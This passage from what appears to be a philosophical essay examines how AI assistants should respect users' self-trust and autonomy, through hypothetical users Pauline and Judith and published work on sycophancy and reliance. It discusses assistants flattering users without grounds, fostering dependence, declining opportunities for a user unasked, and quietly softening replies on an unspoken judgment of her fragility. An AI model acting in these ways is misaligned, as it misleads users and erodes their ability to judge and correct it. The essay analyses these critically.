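The assistant does judge whether the partner's claim has any support and, if she says more, how he treats her. But it would judge these the same way if she wanted the job.

### Accurate self-doubt and unfounded praise

Pauline's low opinion of herself may be right. Suppose she tells the assistant that last year she signed a supplier's contract without reading it, which cost the company a large sum, and later lent her savings to a cousin who had already cheated two relatives. By McLeod's standard, self-distrust that fits the facts may still be unjustified, depending on where it came from. To apply McLeod's condition, the assistant has to judge how competent Pauline is and whether she learned of her weakness from her record or from her partner.

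The AI is badly placed to judge either, because all its evidence comes from Pauline. If she has adopted her partner's view, she will mostly remember her mistakes. A woman with the same record and no such partner could send the same message, and so could a woman with an excellent record whose partner keeps reminding her of two bad memories.

The assistant can instead help Pauline judge for herself. It might suggest that she write down the last ten decisions she made at work, including the ones that went well, and what she knew when she made each one. It should not pick out only her successes, because that would mislead her in the other direction. The exercise will not help someone who, like the doctor's wife, takes everything she does as a sign of what is wrong with her. Talking with a colleague who has worked beside her will probably help her more than talking longer with the assistant.

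If the list confirms that Pauline is careless with contracts, withdrawing may be a good decision. She could tell her manager that she would like some training and hopes to apply next year, or she could conclude that people like her should leave decisions to others. The assistant can write an email for her in either case, but only in the second has she stopped trusting herself to know what to do about her weakness. It can offer to mention training in the email without telling her whether she has lost that trust.

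The assistant could also raise Pauline's confidence by telling her that she would make a brilliant manager, though it has no idea whether she would. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid sycophancy and count flattery among the things people often see as corrosive. The philosophical accounts differ on this. An assistant designed only to raise users' sense of worthiness, as Benson defined it in 1994, would have no reason to avoid false praise, but McLeod's condition would give it one.

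Unfounded praise also has practical risks. If Pauline takes the job because of it and does badly, she will have new evidence that her partner was right. If she does well, she may still have learned only to rely on the assistant's opinion of her instead of her partner's, like the employee in Allen's example who depends on his supervisor's flattery. A developer could easily miss this, since people tend to like sycophantic replies and a company that measured its success by users' confidence or satisfaction would reward flattery.

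The assistant can still encourage her without claiming more than its limited evidence supports. It can tell her that many new managers learn to read contracts after they start, which is a claim about managers in general. If she has just explained the duties of the job clearly, it can tell her so.

### Wanting the AI to decide

Now suppose Pauline gets tired of the question and asks the assistant to decide for her, as some Claude users did in Sharma and colleagues' study. She promises to do whatever it recommends.

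Askell and colleagues propose a test for such cases: reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. The test is sensible for code, but Pauline would endorse her reliance on the assistant because she thinks she can't make decisions, which is also why she relies on it.

They also want Claude to discourage reliance when it can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in the person's interest. That would cover Pauline, but it depends on a judgment about what is good for her, not only on what she would endorse. Claude need not judge her preference for one job over the other, but it would be judging, at least partly, her preference for having someone else choose. An assistant that always refused to choose would rule out something people may want.

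Many people who want others to choose for them don't doubt themselves. A man who finds shopping dull may ask the assistant to pick a colour for his kitchen, then use it the same day. Making him reflect on his values first would be absurd. Westlund's account helps distinguish him from Pauline, since if his sister hates the colour, he can say that he didn't care much and wanted to get it done. If Pauline's manager asks why she withdrew and she can only say that the assistant thought it best and usually knows best, she is deferring in the way Westlund thinks incompatible with autonomy.

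An assistant could therefore give Pauline a recommendation with reasons, so that she can answer for what she decides. It might say that it would leave her name in, because she enjoys the work and the only reason she has given against the job is her partner's remark. It might add that two nights a week away would be a good reason to withdraw if she minds them. She can accept these reasons, correct them or ignore them. The assistant can't make her do more than obey, but it has at least not asked her to take its answer on trust.

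Future assistants may act before the user asks. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses systems that "intercept" a person's initiative by predicting what she would do and doing it for her. Schiller and colleagues ask whether people can feel that they own, and take responsibility for, work that draws on knowledge they don't have. They also discuss Iason Gabriel and colleagues' definition, on which an assistant acts in line with the user's expectations and avoids actions that would surprise her. Schiller and colleagues take this to require that she can recognise the assistant's actions as ones she would or could have taken herself.

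Pauline's case suggests a problem with this standard. An assistant with access to her email might learn that she always turns down opportunities, and decline the next one for her. She would not be surprised, because she would recognise it as what she would have done. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask permission before it does something new for the user, but that would not protect Pauline, because refusing is not new for her. An assistant that predicts her perfectly would keep acting on her low opinion of herself, perhaps after she had begun to change it. It would do better to ask her before it closes off an option, however confident it is about her answer.

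Rules that users can switch off raise a related difficulty. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has added "defaults" on supporting human agency, and under the 2025 version of the Spec users could override many of the defaults. If that applies to the new ones, a user can tell the model to stop encouraging her to think for herself. This respects people who find such encouragement tiresome, like the man with the kitchen, but users who trust their own judgment least may be the most likely to switch it off.

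### Religious obedience

Suppose Judith's reason is her church, rather than her children, and the church teaches that a wife should not take a post that puts her in authority over men. A strong substantive assistant would probably question her decision. A content-neutral one would write the email unless she seemed to have had no chance to think. A weak substantive assistant has a harder task, because Judith may be like Ruth, who obeyed her husband but thought herself his equal, or like Carol, who did not think herself her husband's equal.

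To find out, the assistant would have to ask her something like whether she thinks she matters as much as her husband. Few people who want help with an email expect such a question, and from a company's software it could easily feel like a test of her faith. Under the policy of treating users as answerable, the assistant doesn't need to ask. Judith has given a reason, she can explain it to anyone whose question she thinks is fair, and the assistant can help her put it tactfully to a manager who does not share her religion.

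Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) doubt that autonomy is the right thing to respect. Their paper, *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands persons through their relationships with others. They prefer a principle of "respect for persons" because they think respect for autonomy, as bioethicists use the phrase, neglects people's ties to their communities. Their principle covers both individual choices and communal relations, and it extends to people whom others consider less able to reason.

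This is a useful correction to an assistant that treats consulting other people as a weakness. Judith can trust herself and still want to ask the elders of her church before she sends the email. But respect for persons does not settle what to do when the community itself tells someone that she is unfit to decide anything, because the value of communal ties then conflicts with her dignity as a person.

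If Judith writes that her church assigns different roles to men and women, she is stating a religious commitment, and the assistant has no reason to challenge it when she has only asked for an email. If she writes that she can't reason about budgets because women can't, she is making a false factual claim, and the assistant can say so once and then write the email. The two can overlap, because some doctrines about roles include claims about women's abilities. In those cases, the assistant can't correct Judith's view of her own competence without contradicting part of what she believes. Weak substantive theories face the same difficulty when a low view of oneself is part of a person's values.

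If Judith asks what others in her tradition think, the assistant can describe the range of opinions, including those of women who accept the religion but reject the rule. She needs to know that such criticism exists before she can weigh it. Westlund requires that a person be open to challenge, but this does not justify the assistant in continuing to challenge Judith whenever she writes.

### Long relationships with an assistant

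Judith and Pauline have each sent only a message or two, but many people talk to the same assistant for months. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this changes what it means for an AI to do what its users want, because people's preferences and judgments shift as they use it. Alignment researchers have often assumed, for convenience, that human goals are stable and exist independently of the system. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem socioaffective alignment, which concerns how an AI behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user.

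"Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" predicts that people will feel they have a relationship with an AI, not just a series of exchanges, as assistants become more personalised and do more on their users' behalf. An assistant that remembers what a user has told it is harder to replace, and its conversations with her form a continuous history. The paper argues that it makes little difference that the AI does not feel anything, since the user's perception of a relationship is enough to affect her. It describes dilemmas within one person, such as balancing immediate against long-term well-being, protecting autonomy, and enjoying an AI companion while keeping human friends. It proposes judging a system by whether it supports people's basic psychological needs or exploits them.

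Like weak substantive theories, this approach is concerned with how a relationship affects a person, and not only with whether she gets what she asks for. It also makes the three policies harder to follow. In a single exchange, an assistant can check whether its reply gives Pauline an unfounded reason to doubt herself. Over a year, she might start checking every email with it and come to feel unable to write one alone, even though each reply was helpful and none mentioned her ability. To notice this, the assistant would have to consider the pattern of her requests, and it might still be unable to tell growing dependence from a busier job.

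The test of endorsement on reflection also becomes less informative. If the assistant has spent a year helping Pauline think about her life, it has helped shape the standards she would use to judge it. Her approval may be sincere and well considered, but it is not independent evidence that the assistant has treated her well. The same problem arises for Christman's theory in the case of the doctor's wife.

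A long acquaintance also gives the assistant evidence of Pauline's competence. Suppose that over the year it has seen her compare four mortgages, settle a dispute with a builder and talk her sister out of a bad investment. It can remind her of these when she repeats her partner's opinion. McLeod could approve of this encouragement, because it rests on what Pauline has done and concerns the ability she doubts. The assistant now has better grounds for building up her self-worth, but it also has more influence over her, so its mistakes would affect her more.

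It therefore matters how an assistant uses what it remembers. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Model Spec tells the model to adapt to a user's history without generalising too far from it, and to do so silently or naturally where possible. Silence is harmless when the assistant remembers that Judith prefers short emails. It is more troubling if the assistant has concluded that Pauline is fragile and begins to soften its criticism and leave out difficult options, because she would not know that it had judged her competence. The doctor's wife at least knew what her husband thought of her and could in principle have disputed it. If an assistant relies on an opinion about Pauline's judgment, treating her as answerable means telling her what the opinion is and letting her correct it.
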